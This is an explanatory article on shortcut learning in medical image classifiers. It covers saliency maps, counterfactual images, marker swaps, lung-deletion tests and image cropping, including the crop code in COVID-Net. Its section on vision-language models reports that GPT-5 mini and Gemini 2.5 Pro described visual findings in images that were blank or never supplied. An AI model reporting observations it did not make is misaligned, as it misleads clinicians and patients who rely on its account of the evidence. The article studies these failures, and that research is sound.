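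importance of pixel *i* = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

where α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the fade has gone.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted side markers, the arrows and notes on X-rays copied from papers, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one image of a COVID-19 patient, the map highlighted the bottom corners most strongly. To check the maps, the researchers replaced the 10% of pixels ranked highest in each of 100 X-rays with pixels from an average COVID-19 image. This changed the network's output much more than replacing the same number of random pixels.

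That check supports the maps overall but does not show that the network relies on every area they highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with networks whose shortcuts they knew. In one experiment, networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the training images from the pre-puberty group. They then added the tag to images that a network had placed in another group and counted how often the network switched to the pre-puberty group. They classed a network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artificial cue they tested.

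Several kinds of saliency map highlighted the tag when a network relied on it. But the maps could also suggest reliance on the tag in normal networks, so a highlighted tag does not prove that a network uses it as a shortcut. When the images had no tag, the maps did not reliably show which networks relied on it. A developer who did not already suspect the tag would therefore have had trouble finding the problem.

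Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether dog breed classifiers were fit for use. Participants who did not know about the possible shortcuts failed to detect them with any of the methods. Saliency maps were not effective even for those who did know.

Shoulder position in the COVID-19 study shows another way a map can miss a cue. The map for a negative X-ray did not highlight the shoulders, but after DeGrave and colleagues copied them to the top corners of the image, the map highlighted them and the model's COVID-19 score rose.

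Saliency maps can also look reassuring when the diagnosis is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested each on 303,768 decisions about images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings in the Stanford images, the map's peak fell on the abnormality at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points radiologists chose.

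They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's total importance in the chest region by the share of the image the region occupied. A value of 1 means that the importance was spread evenly. For DenseNet-121, the type of network that DeGrave and colleagues mainly used, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect positive results. Fewer than 3% of positive results had a value below 1, although between 47% and 64% of all positive results were wrong, depending on the site.

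The map's concentration on the chest separated correct positive results from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. More concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the NIH, but more likely to accompany correct results in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69. Combining the two measures hardly helped at the NIH and made detection worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues did not examine side markers, and many of these errors probably had nothing to do with shortcuts, but the study shows that a map centred on the chest is little indication of whether a diagnosis is right.

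These maps were also too coarse to isolate a marker. The researchers mainly used Grad-CAM, which computes the importance of each image region from one of the network's last layers. For DenseNet-121, it produced a 10 by 10 grid over an image of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell was 32 pixels wide. A marker letter would be about 11 pixels tall at that size, so a cell containing it would also cover much of the area around it.

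Some saliency maps look nearly the same after researchers randomise the network's weights, a more basic problem that *RoentMod* (2025) cites. Such maps may show edges in the image instead of what the network relied on. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the weights, their Grad-CAM maps did change, so the problem does not affect every method and network.

Many audits also use too few maps. Developers of several COVID-19 classifiers had each published one to three maps and noted no shortcuts. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warns that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and show problems only across many. Examining many maps by eye takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups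 similar maps to reveal the different strategies a network uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* proposes a numerical audit that uses correlations between maps to find regions linked to a possible shortcut. Both methods can show where to look, but researchers still have to test whether the region affects the classifier's predictions.

### Redrawing X-rays as the opposite diagnosis

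A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray would have to differ for a classifier to change its prediction. DeGrave and colleagues generated such images with a CycleGAN, which consists of four networks trained together. One generator redraws negative X-rays as positive, and another does the reverse. Two discriminators learn to tell the redrawn images from real ones, while the generators learn to make the two indistinguishable. Training also penalises the generators when an image that is redrawn and then converted back differs from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

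The generators made the lungs whiter or darker, much as COVID-19 or its absence would, so the datasets contained real signs of disease. The generators also often added or removed side markers and notes, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

The CycleGAN learned from the datasets, not the classifiers, so these changes show only which differences a classifier could have used. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran their original classifiers on the redrawn images. Against the original diagnoses, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for the web–NIH classifier and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the Spanish one. An AUC this close to 0 means the classifiers usually took the redrawn images for the opposite diagnosis. The generators had evidently changed most of what the classifiers used. But they changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

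Newer image generators may allow more precise tests. *RoentMod* introduces a model that edits chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. It also says one earlier approach "suffers from hallucinations", meaning it adds features that should not be there. If a generator changes anything besides the feature under test, the cause of a change in the classifier's score is uncertain.

### Swapping the markers

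Researchers can test a marker on its own by moving it from one image to another. They usually measure the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the disease. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and each increase of 2.3 multiplies the odds by about ten. This scale shows changes that are hard to see in probabilities close to 0 or 1.

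The following procedure is based on the one that DeGrave and colleagues used:

1. Pick test images at random from those with a visible marker, and pair each positive image with a negative one.
2. Record the network's log-odds for each original image.
3. Cut out a rectangle around each marker, swap the two rectangles, and record how much each image's log-odds change.
4. As a control, swap 1,000 randomly placed patches of the same size between the same two images, and record each change.
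5. For each image, count the random patches that moved the log-odds further in the expected direction than the marker did. If there are *r* of them among *n* patches, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1).
6. Repeat this for many images, and test whether the marker usually has a larger effect than the average random patch.

DeGrave and colleagues illustrate a pair of X-rays with swapped markers. The negative X-ray's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01 with the positive image's marker, raising the network's predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive X-ray's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37 with the negative image's marker, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. Although the marker strongly affected both scores, other features kept the positive X-ray's score high.

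The p-values were 0.001 for the positive image and 0.005 for the negative one. With 1,000 patches, this means no random patch lowered the positive image's score more than the marker did, and four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. DeGrave and colleagues then tested 20 randomly chosen X-rays with markers from the Spanish dataset, ten positive and ten negative. In all 20, swapping the marker changed the score more than the average random patch did.

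They tested shoulder position in a similar way, by copying the area around the collarbones of a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image. The log-odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77, which is an increase in probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. In all 20 X-rays of a random sample, the effect was again larger than that of the average random patch. Removing every marker would not necessarily stop a network from relying on shoulder position.

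The random patches control for the disturbance of pasting part of one image into another. They control less completely for the letter itself, because most patches contain no high-contrast shape. Swapping markers between two images with the same diagnosis would be a useful additional test. If that changes the score as much as a swap between images with different diagnoses, the network may be reacting to any unfamiliar marker rather than to one it associates with COVID-19.

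The evidence on image edges is less direct. The saliency maps highlighted them and the CycleGAN changed their brightness, but DeGrave and colleagues did not report swapping borders between images. A border is harder to swap than a marker because the strip along the edge often includes the shoulders, arms or abdomen. Other researchers have instead deleted the lungs and tested how well a classifier performs on the rest of the image.

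### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Such a model can answer from the question alone, so researchers first have to check whether it uses the X-ray at all.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that saw only the question, and one was an ordinary image classifier, which answered only the questions about whether a finding was present. For those questions, the researchers replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, who had either the same diagnosis for that finding or the opposite one. In 452 of these cases, a radiologist had marked the area that showed the finding, and the researchers also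 tested the systems with that area covered and, separately, with an area of the same size covered in a far corner. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

| System | Swap, same diagnosis | Swap, opposite diagnosis | Finding covered | Corner covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 3.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 9.8 |
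| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it changed. (Its results for covered images are based on only 25 correct answers.) The other four systems responded to the content of the image, but even they left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these problems. One of the language models given no images answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, more than either LLaVA-Med or Mistral.

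A system that responds to the image may still be using a shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays to the originals only on the finding in question, so the images could also differ in medical devices, markers or beam direction. In the four systems that used the image, swapping in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis changed the answer more often than swapping in one with the same diagnosis, by 23 to 42 percentage points. The difference was 16 to 34 points among questions where the original and both replacements had the same beam direction. Beam direction may therefore explain part of the effect, although the smaller difference could also reflect the different selection of questions.

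A black rectangle covering part of an X-ray is unusual and may affect the answer by itself, and it may leave some evidence of the disease visible. Two radiologists who read the covered images changed 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers and kept the rest, so keeping an answer does not show that a reader was using something irrelevant. Covering a corner had little effect, but this does not rule out reliance on markers, because the rectangle covered the corner farthest from the finding, whether or not a marker was there.

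Other experiments add text to the image. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) describes work by Clusmann and colleagues, who found that text placed in medical images could mislead leading vision-language models across six types of imaging, even at low contrast. For three of the four models they tested, having a second copy of the model check the first did not solve the problem.

*Dyslexify* (2025) added text labels to three collections of skin images and used them to test models that match images with written descriptions. It concludes that such text is a realistic cause of failure in medical AI. It also found that text was easier to detect in the internal signals of a chest X-ray model than in those of a skin model, and suggests that the "R" markers in the X-ray training data may explain this.

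The text in these experiments was meant to mislead, whereas a side marker does not name a disease or give an instruction. A marker should therefore affect a diagnosis only if the model has learned to associate the two. The marker-swap procedure can also test for this association in a vision-language model, if the developer can read the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

A model's own explanation cannot replace such a test, because the model may describe things that are not in the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) gives two cases in which GPT-5 mini received a blank image, described visual evidence that did not exist, and still reached the right diagnosis, probably from the clinical details in the question. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to check a retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease but supplied no photograph.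 The model reported small haemorrhages and fatty deposits and gave their locations.

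## What classifiers can do when the lungs are removed

A deletion test hides the organ that should show the disease and measures how well a classifier does without it. A classifier for pneumonia or COVID-19 should depend on the lungs, because these diseases mainly appear there on an X-ray. If it still succeeds with the lungs blanked out, it must be using something else. Researchers do not need to suspect a particular feature beforehand, as they do for a marker swap.

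Some researchers train a new network on images without lungs. If it does well, the rest of the image contains enough information to predict the diagnosis, but a classifier trained on whole images may not use it. Others take a network trained on whole images and test it on images without lungs. If that network does well, it has learned to use something outside the lungs, although it may use the lungs too.

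### Recognising the source without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could recognise images from the COVID-19 Image Data Collection with the lungs hidden. Most early COVID-19 studies took their positive images from this collection. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square over the centre, up to 300 pixels wide, which covers 69% of a square image. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to identify which of four collections an image came from: the COVID-19 collection (144 frontal X-rays at the time), the NIH's, CheXpert, or a set of children's X-rays from Kaggle.

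With the largest square, the network distinguished the COVID-19 collection from the NIH images with an AUC of 0.93, and from each of the other two collections with an AUC of 0.99. It separated the three older collections from one another almost perfectly (0.999). For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUC of 0.76 for a network that detected pneumonia in whole NIH images.

Maguolo and Nanni also tried to make the collections look more alike by equalising the contrast and trimming the images to similar proportions. In this version, which used a smaller square, the network correctly identified the source of only 59 of the 144 COVID-19 images, down from 88. But the lowest AUC was still 0.92, so the network's scores separated the collections well. The researchers describe their results as a minimum, because the square that hid the lungs also hid any clues to the source in the centre of the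 image.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the squares over the lungs and trained networks to separate the COVID-19 collection from two of the other collections, then took the negative test images from the third. The AUC fell to 0.68 when the third collection was the NIH's and 0.62 when it was CheXpert. With the children's X-rays it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers divided the COVID-19 images, which is worse than guessing. The networks labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19. They had apparently learned to recognise the two negative collections used in training and to label everything else COVID-19, and the children's X-rays resembled those two collections even less than the real COVID-19 images did.

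### Diagnosing without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni did not test any published COVID-19 classifiers. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, tested five networks, including two versions of COVID-Net, one of the best-known classifiers. They used software to find the lungs in COVIDx, the compilation on which COVID-Net's developers had trained it, and made five versions of each image: the whole image, only the area inside the lungs' outline, everything outside that outline, only the area inside rectangular boxes around the lungs, and everything outside those boxes. They trained each network from scratch on each version and tested it on the same version. The networks sorted images into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

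| Network | Whole image | Lungs only | Lungs removed | Lung boxes only | Lung boxes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net CXR3-A | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 84.7 |
| COVID-Net CXR4-A | 91.3 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.3 |
| AlexNet | 91.7 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| VGG-11 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 89.7 |

Accuracy here is the average of the detection rates for the three groups, so guessing would score about 33%. Removing the lungs lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points, and removing the boxes lowered it by 3.6 to 10 points. Three of the five networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. The two COVID-Net models detected 88% and 92% of COVID-19 cases with the boxes removed, compared with 87% and 89% on whole images. COVID-Net's training scripts cut off the top 8% of each image, so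 these results cannot be due to text there.

Sadre and colleagues suggest that the networks may be recognising the source of the images, since the COVID-19 images came from a different source than the rest. That can explain how a network identifies COVID-19 without lungs, but not how it distinguishes other pneumonia from normal images. The networks still detected 76% to 88% of the other pneumonias with the boxes removed, so they must have used some further information, such as the patient's position, the shape of the body or a second difference in source.

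COVID-19 compilations are also an extreme case, because an image's source nearly determines its diagnosis. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on 93,203 frontal X-rays from PadChest, a collection from a single Spanish hospital. They studied five diagnoses: pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Like Sadre and colleagues, they made five versions of each image, using the outline of the lungs or a single box around both. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested every network on all five, which gives 25 training and test pairings for each diagnosis.

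When the training and test versions matched, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the lung box removed. The lowest AUC for any diagnosis was 0.74, for pneumonia without the lung box. The area outside the lungs therefore contained information beyond differences between hospitals.

The networks trained on whole images provide more direct evidence about ordinary classifiers. For effusion, their AUC was 0.86 on images without lungs and 0.91 on images that showed only the lung box. On images that showed only the lungs, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. For all five diagnoses, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs.

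Sourget and colleagues then dilated the masks, hiding more and more of the area around the lungs. For most diagnoses, the largest drop in AUC came only at a dilation factor of 100 or higher, when little of the image was left. The AUC for pneumonia stayed above 0.5 until they covered the whole image. Saliency maps of X-rays without lungs also highlighted places at the edge of the image for no reason the researchers could see. These results suggest that the classifiers use features near the border, though even a dilated mask varies with the size of the patient's lungs.

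### What remains outside a lung mask

A mask that hides the lungs leaves much of the patient visible, so a network can succeed without using markers or borders. It should be able to detect cardiomegaly, because the heart is still visible. An effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, and part of it may lie outside the mask. Tubes and pacemakers also remain visible. One of Sourget and colleagues' saliency maps shows that a pacemaker raised the score for cardiomegaly, but the network also used the heart itself.

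Masking out the lungs usually leaves some lung in the image, because most lung masks follow the visible edges of the heart and diaphragm, and parts of the lungs lie behind both. Bombiński, Szatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, measured how much such masks leave out. They took CT scans of 55 people with healthy lungs, flattened each scan into an artificial X-ray, and had two radiologists outline the lungs in both. The outlines on the flat images missed an average of 27.3% of the lungs' volume, with about 23% missed on the right and 33% on the left, where the heart covers more. For individual patients, the loss ranged from about 18% to 41%. An X-ray with the "lungs removed" can therefore still show pneumonia behind the heart. Removing a box around both lungs also removes that area, so a network's success on the remaining image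 is stronger evidence that it is using something other than the disease.

The rest of the body also gives information about the patient. Sourget and colleagues trained a simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the beam. Its AUC was 0.72 for effusion, 0.77 for cardiomegaly, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. Networks can predict sex and beam direction from an X-ray almost perfectly, so part of their success without lungs probably comes from such facts. These facts are unlikely to explain all of that success, because the networks' AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia when the training and test image versions matched.

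To check whether signs of disease were still visible, the researchers asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 X-rays, 15 of each version. The 30 images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five diagnoses, and the resident found two. Both were in images with only the outlined lungs removed, and one was an enlarged heart. This suggests the networks were using features a doctor would not. But the resident also found many of the whole images difficult, partly because nobody had told him the direction of the beam, and one reader's misses do not prove that the images contained no signs of disease.

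In photographs used to detect glaucoma, the information outside the optic disc may well be a genuine sign of disease. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs of the retina with a black circle over the disc. The AUC was 0.94 on whole photographs and still about 0.87 when the circle was 60% as wide as the image, hiding the disc and a large area around it. On photographs from another collection, the figures were 0.87 and 0.80.

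Hemelings and colleagues attribute this to thinning of the nerve fibre layer that spreads out from the disc. Their saliency maps, averaged over the test images, highlighted the areas above and below the disc where this layer is thickest and glaucoma tends to damage it. A developer who assumed all the evidence was in the disc would have mistaken a real sign of glaucoma for a shortcut.

But age may also have helped these networks. Glaucoma correlated with age (0.56) in the training hospital's data, and no patient under 20 had it. Networks that saw only a speck at the centre of the disc, 1% of the size of the image, still had an AUC of 0.67 for glaucoma. They could not estimate the cup-to-disc ratio from the same speck. This ratio compares the hollow in the middle of the disc with the whole disc, and is the usual measure of damage to it. Some of the networks' success therefore probably came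 from a more general property of the photograph, perhaps its colour.

### What the outline of the mask gives away

Blanking out the lungs along their edges leaves a lung-shaped hole, which still gives a network information about how large the lungs are, how far the heart extends into the chest and whether fluid has cut off a lower corner. Sadre and colleagues included the boxes for this reason. All five of their networks did worse with the boxes removed than with the lungs removed, by 1.7 to 5.6 percentage points. The outline may account for some of this difference, but the boxes also covered tissue around the lungs.

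Sourget and colleagues found a clearer example in Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 retinal photographs from three makes of camera. They repeated the test for glaucoma, with the optic disc in place of the lungs. Networks trained and tested on the same version had these AUCs:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
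| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Only the disc, along its outline | 0.78 |

The networks did little better than guessing without the disc, which is reassuring, but they may still have used a shortcut when given the outlined disc. They did better with it than with the whole photograph, which contains everything in the outlined version and more. One explanation is that the black surroundings made the disc's size easy to read, so a network could have predicted glaucoma from size instead of the cup-to-disc ratio.

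To test how much a mask's size could reveal, the researchers changed it according to the diagnosis, and the AUC rose to 1.0. This shows that a mask can reveal the diagnosis even when the pixels inside it do not. The same could happen in chest X-rays if a disease changes the size or shape of the lung mask. Because the researchers created the link between size and diagnosis themselves, the result does not show how much natural differences in disc size contribute.

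The eye results also show that a classifier can pass a deletion test and still use a shortcut. If the shortcut is a property of the organ, such as the size of the disc, hiding the organ also hides the shortcut. For the same reason, the test would miss a chest drain that lay entirely over the lungs.

### Reading high and low scores

The whole-image networks may have had an AUC of 0.47 on lungs alone because they had not been trained on images of lungs against a black background. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that they had learned nothing from the lungs. Networks trained on such images had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion, so the images still contained useful information, in the lungs or their outline.

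Sourget and colleagues' other measurements fit this explanation. They compared the numbers a whole-image network produced just before its final decision for each original X-ray and for its masked versions. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, average similarity to the original was lowest for the lungs alone, at 0.76, compared with 0.83 for images without the lung box, 0.89 for the lung box alone and 0.90 for images without lungs. Similarity is only a rough guide, though, since two versions of an image may seem alike because they share many pixels.

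Hemelings and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar images more directly by comparing networks with and without retraining. When the largest circle covered the photograph, the networks trained on covered images explained 37% of the variation in cup-to-disc ratio between patients, and the network trained on whole images explained 17%. With a circle only 20% as wide as the image, just enough to hide the disc, the whole-image network explained none of it. The smaller circle left more of the retina visible, so the circle itself must have caused the worse result, not a lack of information. However, retraining never raised the AUC for detecting glaucoma by more than 0.03, so the size of this problem depends on the task.

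A high AUC without the lungs can also mislead, because the AUC depends only on how a network ranks the images. Suppose haze in the lungs adds 4 to a network's log-odds of disease and a marker adds 1. Every diseased patient in the test has both, and no healthy patient has either. With the lungs hidden, each diseased image still scores 1 higher than each healthy one, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0. Yet on whole images the marker accounts for only a fifth of the difference in score. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also reporting how much the log-odds change when they hide the lungs.

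### Designing a better deletion test

A good test should hide all the places where the disease could show, which a standard lung mask does not. Chapagai and colleagues defined a suitable region for their study of saliency maps. They drew the smallest convex shape containing the lungs and heart, extended it a little below the lungs, and dilated it by 2.5% of the image size. Masking this region would hide the heart and most of the lung tissue behind it. It might also hide a marker close to the body, and the test would then understate how much the network relied on markers.

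The hidden area should also reveal nothing about the patient. A fixed shape, like Maguolo and Nanni's square, is the same for everyone but fits some patients poorly. Alternatively, researchers can give each image a mask from a randomly chosen patient, enlarged enough to cover both patients' lungs. To test whether the masks reveal the diagnosis, they can train a classifier on the masks alone, as black and white shapes. If it predicts the diagnosis, they should not credit similar accuracy on the images with hidden lungs to markers or borders.

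Researchers can separate the effect of losing the lungs from the effect of a large black patch by covering an equal area elsewhere in the image. Lotfinia and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by covering corners. Several positions are better than one, since any single patch might cover a marker. Testing networks with and without retraining would also help. If only the retrained network succeeds, the information is present outside the lungs, but there is little evidence that the original classifier used it.

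A classifier tested on images without lungs should usually be compared with a higher baseline than an AUC of 0.5. In PadChest, age, sex and beam direction gave an AUC of up to 0.77, so a network that scores 0.75 without lungs may have learned only those three things. When the images come from several collections, Maguolo and Nanni recommend comparing the classifier with one that recognises only which collection an image came from. A doctor's reading of the images without lungs is also useful if the same doctor reads the whole images, which shows how many diagnoses were visible before the lungs were removed.

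Even with these controls, removing the lungs cannot show whether a network relies on a side marker or a wide heart. Researchers would have to remove the markers, text and borders from the images without lungs as well, then test the network again. A large drop in performance would suggest that the network had been using them, while a small drop would suggest that it had used the rest of the body or a signal spread throughout the image. Researchers could then swap the markers on whole X-rays to find out whether the network still uses them when the lungs are visible.

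## Cropping a fixed percentage of the image

The simplest way to remove text, markers and borders from an image is to cut off its edges, where most of them are. Developers have to apply the same crop to the training images and to every image later given to the classifier, or the two sets will not match.

### COVID-Net's 8%

The best-known example is COVID-Net, a network that Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) trained on 13,975 chest X-rays they compiled from five public collections. Only 358 of the X-rays showed COVID-19. Before training, they cut off the top 8% of each image to "mitigate commonly-found embedded textual information". They give no reason for choosing 8% and do not say how much text lay further down.

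All three network designs that Wang and colleagues compared used the cropped images, so COVID-Net's accuracy of 93.3% does not show what the crop contributed. To check whether the network relied on text, they also used a method called GSInquire to find the areas that mattered most in several X-rays of COVID-19 patients. These areas were mainly in the lungs, and they concluded that the network was not relying on embedded symbols or on anything outside the body. A few examples are weak support for that conclusion, particularly as Sadre and colleagues later found that retrained versions of COVID-Net did almost as well with the lungs removed from the images.

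The preprint that Wang and colleagues posted in May 2020 does not mention a crop but reports the same 93.3%, so they were probably already cropping the images. A preprocessing step like this is easy to leave out of a paper, and anyone who tests the network on uncropped images will get different results.

In the project's code, the file that loads the images, *data.py*, cuts off the top 8%, trims the longer dimension equally at both ends to make the image square, and resizes it to 480 by 480 pixels. The function that makes the first cut removes 15% by default, so the developers may have tried a larger crop.

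The figure was still 8% in CXR-2, a model that COVID-Net released in March 2021. CXR-3, released that October, takes two versions of each X-ray. The first is the whole image, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. In *data.py*, the code that loads the second has the comment "without crop" and sets the top crop to zero, but a later line overrides this with the usual 8%. The second version therefore loses its top edge, apparently by mistake, while the first keeps any text there.

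CXR-3 detected 97.5% of the COVID-19 cases in the project's test set, compared with 95.5% for CXR-2. The network's design also changed, so these figures cannot show whether having the text in the images helped. As of May 2025, the developers had not changed the code since February 2023, according to its Ecosyste.ms index page, *COVID-Net Open Source Initiative*.

### Why developers use a percentage

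Cropping by percentage suits collections with varied image sizes. Two hundred pixels is 8% of the height of a 2,500-pixel-high X-ray, but 20% of a 1,000-pixel copy from a website. The crop takes a line or two of code and needs no annotations or second network to find the lungs. Another team can reproduce it exactly from a single number.

A fixed crop has another advantage over a lung mask or a lung-box crop, which both vary from patient to patient. The outline of a mask, or how much a lung-box crop enlarges the image, can reveal something about the disease. A fixed crop removes the same percentage of every image, so that percentage cannot depend on the diagnosis.

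However, a fixed crop can remove different things depending on the diagnosis. If someone has already trimmed an X-ray for publication, cropping another 8% may remove lung instead of text, and in COVID-Net's data many of the images from publications were of COVID-19 patients. In the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues studied, COVID-19 patients' shoulders also tended to be closer to the top of the image, so the same crop would remove more of their anatomy.

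Many developers crop their images without intending to remove anything in particular. A common method for photographs shrinks the image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, a ratio that *preprocess_crop.py*, a developer's script, describes as apparently the most common. On a square image, this removes 6.25% from each side. On an upright X-ray of 35 by 43 cm whose shorter side becomes 256 pixels, it removes 6.25% from the left and right and about 14% from the top and bottom. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, removed centre cropping from all the raw-data loaders in its medical imaging library, *mednet*, to avoid cutting into the lungs.

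### What a crop removes

Cropping a fraction *p* from each side of an image leaves 1 − 2*p* of its width and height, and therefore (1 − 2*p*)² of its area. Because the network's input has a fixed size, software then enlarges the remaining image by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*p*). The last column of the table shows the height of a 15 mm marker letter if it remained after the crop, for an image 43 cm high and a network input of 224 pixels.

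| Cut from each side | Area kept | Enlargement | Height of a surviving letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 7.8 pixels |
| 5% | 81% | 1.11 | 8.7 pixels |
| 8% | 71% | 1.19 | 9.3 pixels |
| 10% | 64% | 1.25 | 9.8 pixels |
| 15% | 49% | 1.43 | 11.2 pixels |

Cropping 15% from each side discards about half of the image. Enlarging what remains gives the network finer detail in the lungs, but it also makes any surviving marker easier to read and increases differences in position. If one group's shoulders are on average 4% of the image height closer to the top than another's, a 10% crop from each side increases the difference to 5%.

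COVID-Net's procedure is harder to follow because it combines a top crop with a square crop. Suppose an upright X-ray of 35 by 43 cm has 60 pixels per centimetre, so it is 2,100 pixels wide and 2,580 high. The word "PORTABLE" occupies rows 40 to 100 from the top. The lungs begin at row 230, and a side marker 90 pixels tall begins at row 310, 12% of the way down.

1. The top crop removes 8% of the height, or 206 rows. The text is gone. The marker is intact, and so are the lungs, with 24 rows (4 mm) to spare.
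2. The image is now 2,100 by 2,374 pixels. To make it square, the program removes another 137 rows from the top and 137 from the bottom.
3. The total cut at the top is 343 rows, or 13.3% of the original height. It takes off the upper third of the marker and the top 1.9 cm of the lungs.
4. The program shrinks the remaining 2,100 by 2,100 pixels to 480 by 480.

In this example, cropping removes some lung and leaves most of the marker. A network may well be able to read what remains of the letter, since the one Filice and Frantz trained could read markers partly cut off by the image edge.

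The same code removes different parts of the image if the radiographer turned the detector sideways or used a square one:

| Original image | Cut from top | Cut from bottom | Cut from left and right | Area kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, 35 × 43 cm | 13.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 81% |
| Square, 43 × 43 cm | 8% | 0% | 4% each | 85% |
| Sideways, 43 × 35 cm | 8% | 0% | 12.6% each | 69% |

A marker 12% from the top and 6% from the side would lose its upper part in the upright image, stay whole in the square one and disappear from the sideways one. If one hospital turns its detectors sideways more often than another, the same fixed crop removes markers at different rates in the two hospitals. Developers can avoid this by choosing separate percentages for upright and sideways images, or by stretching the images instead of cutting them square, although stretching distorts the anatomy.

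Losing the edges of the lungs matters more for some diseases than for others. In an upright patient, air from a pneumothorax tends to collect at the top of the lung, and a small effusion first blunts the lung's lower outer corner. A crop that clips these areas could remove the only sign of either condition while leaving a large pneumonia fully visible. If the lungs are 30 cm across and centred in an image 35 cm wide, the margin on each side is 2.5 cm. Cutting 10% of the width from each side removes 3.5 cm, including the outermost centimetre of each lung.

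### Cropping, padding and resizing

The effect of a crop also depends on whether it comes before or after padding. Suppose a developer first pads the upright image to a square by adding a black strip 240 pixels wide to both the left and right. An 8% crop then removes 206 pixels from each side of the square. This cuts into the X-ray at the top and bottom but removes only padding at the left and right, so the original side edges remain, along with any markers next to them.

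Cropping first removes 8% from each side of the X-ray itself. If the developer then pads the result to a square, new black strips take up the same share of the width as before (9.3% on each side) and still reveal the shape of the original image. Cropping to a square avoids the strips but has the drawbacks described above.

It is also better to crop the image before shrinking it, because this keeps more detail. If a program shrinks a 43 cm high X-ray to a height of 224 pixels and then crops 8% from each side, 188 pixels remain, each covering 1.9 mm. Enlarging the image back to 224 pixels adds no detail. If the program crops first and then shrinks the image to 224 pixels, each pixel covers 1.6 mm.

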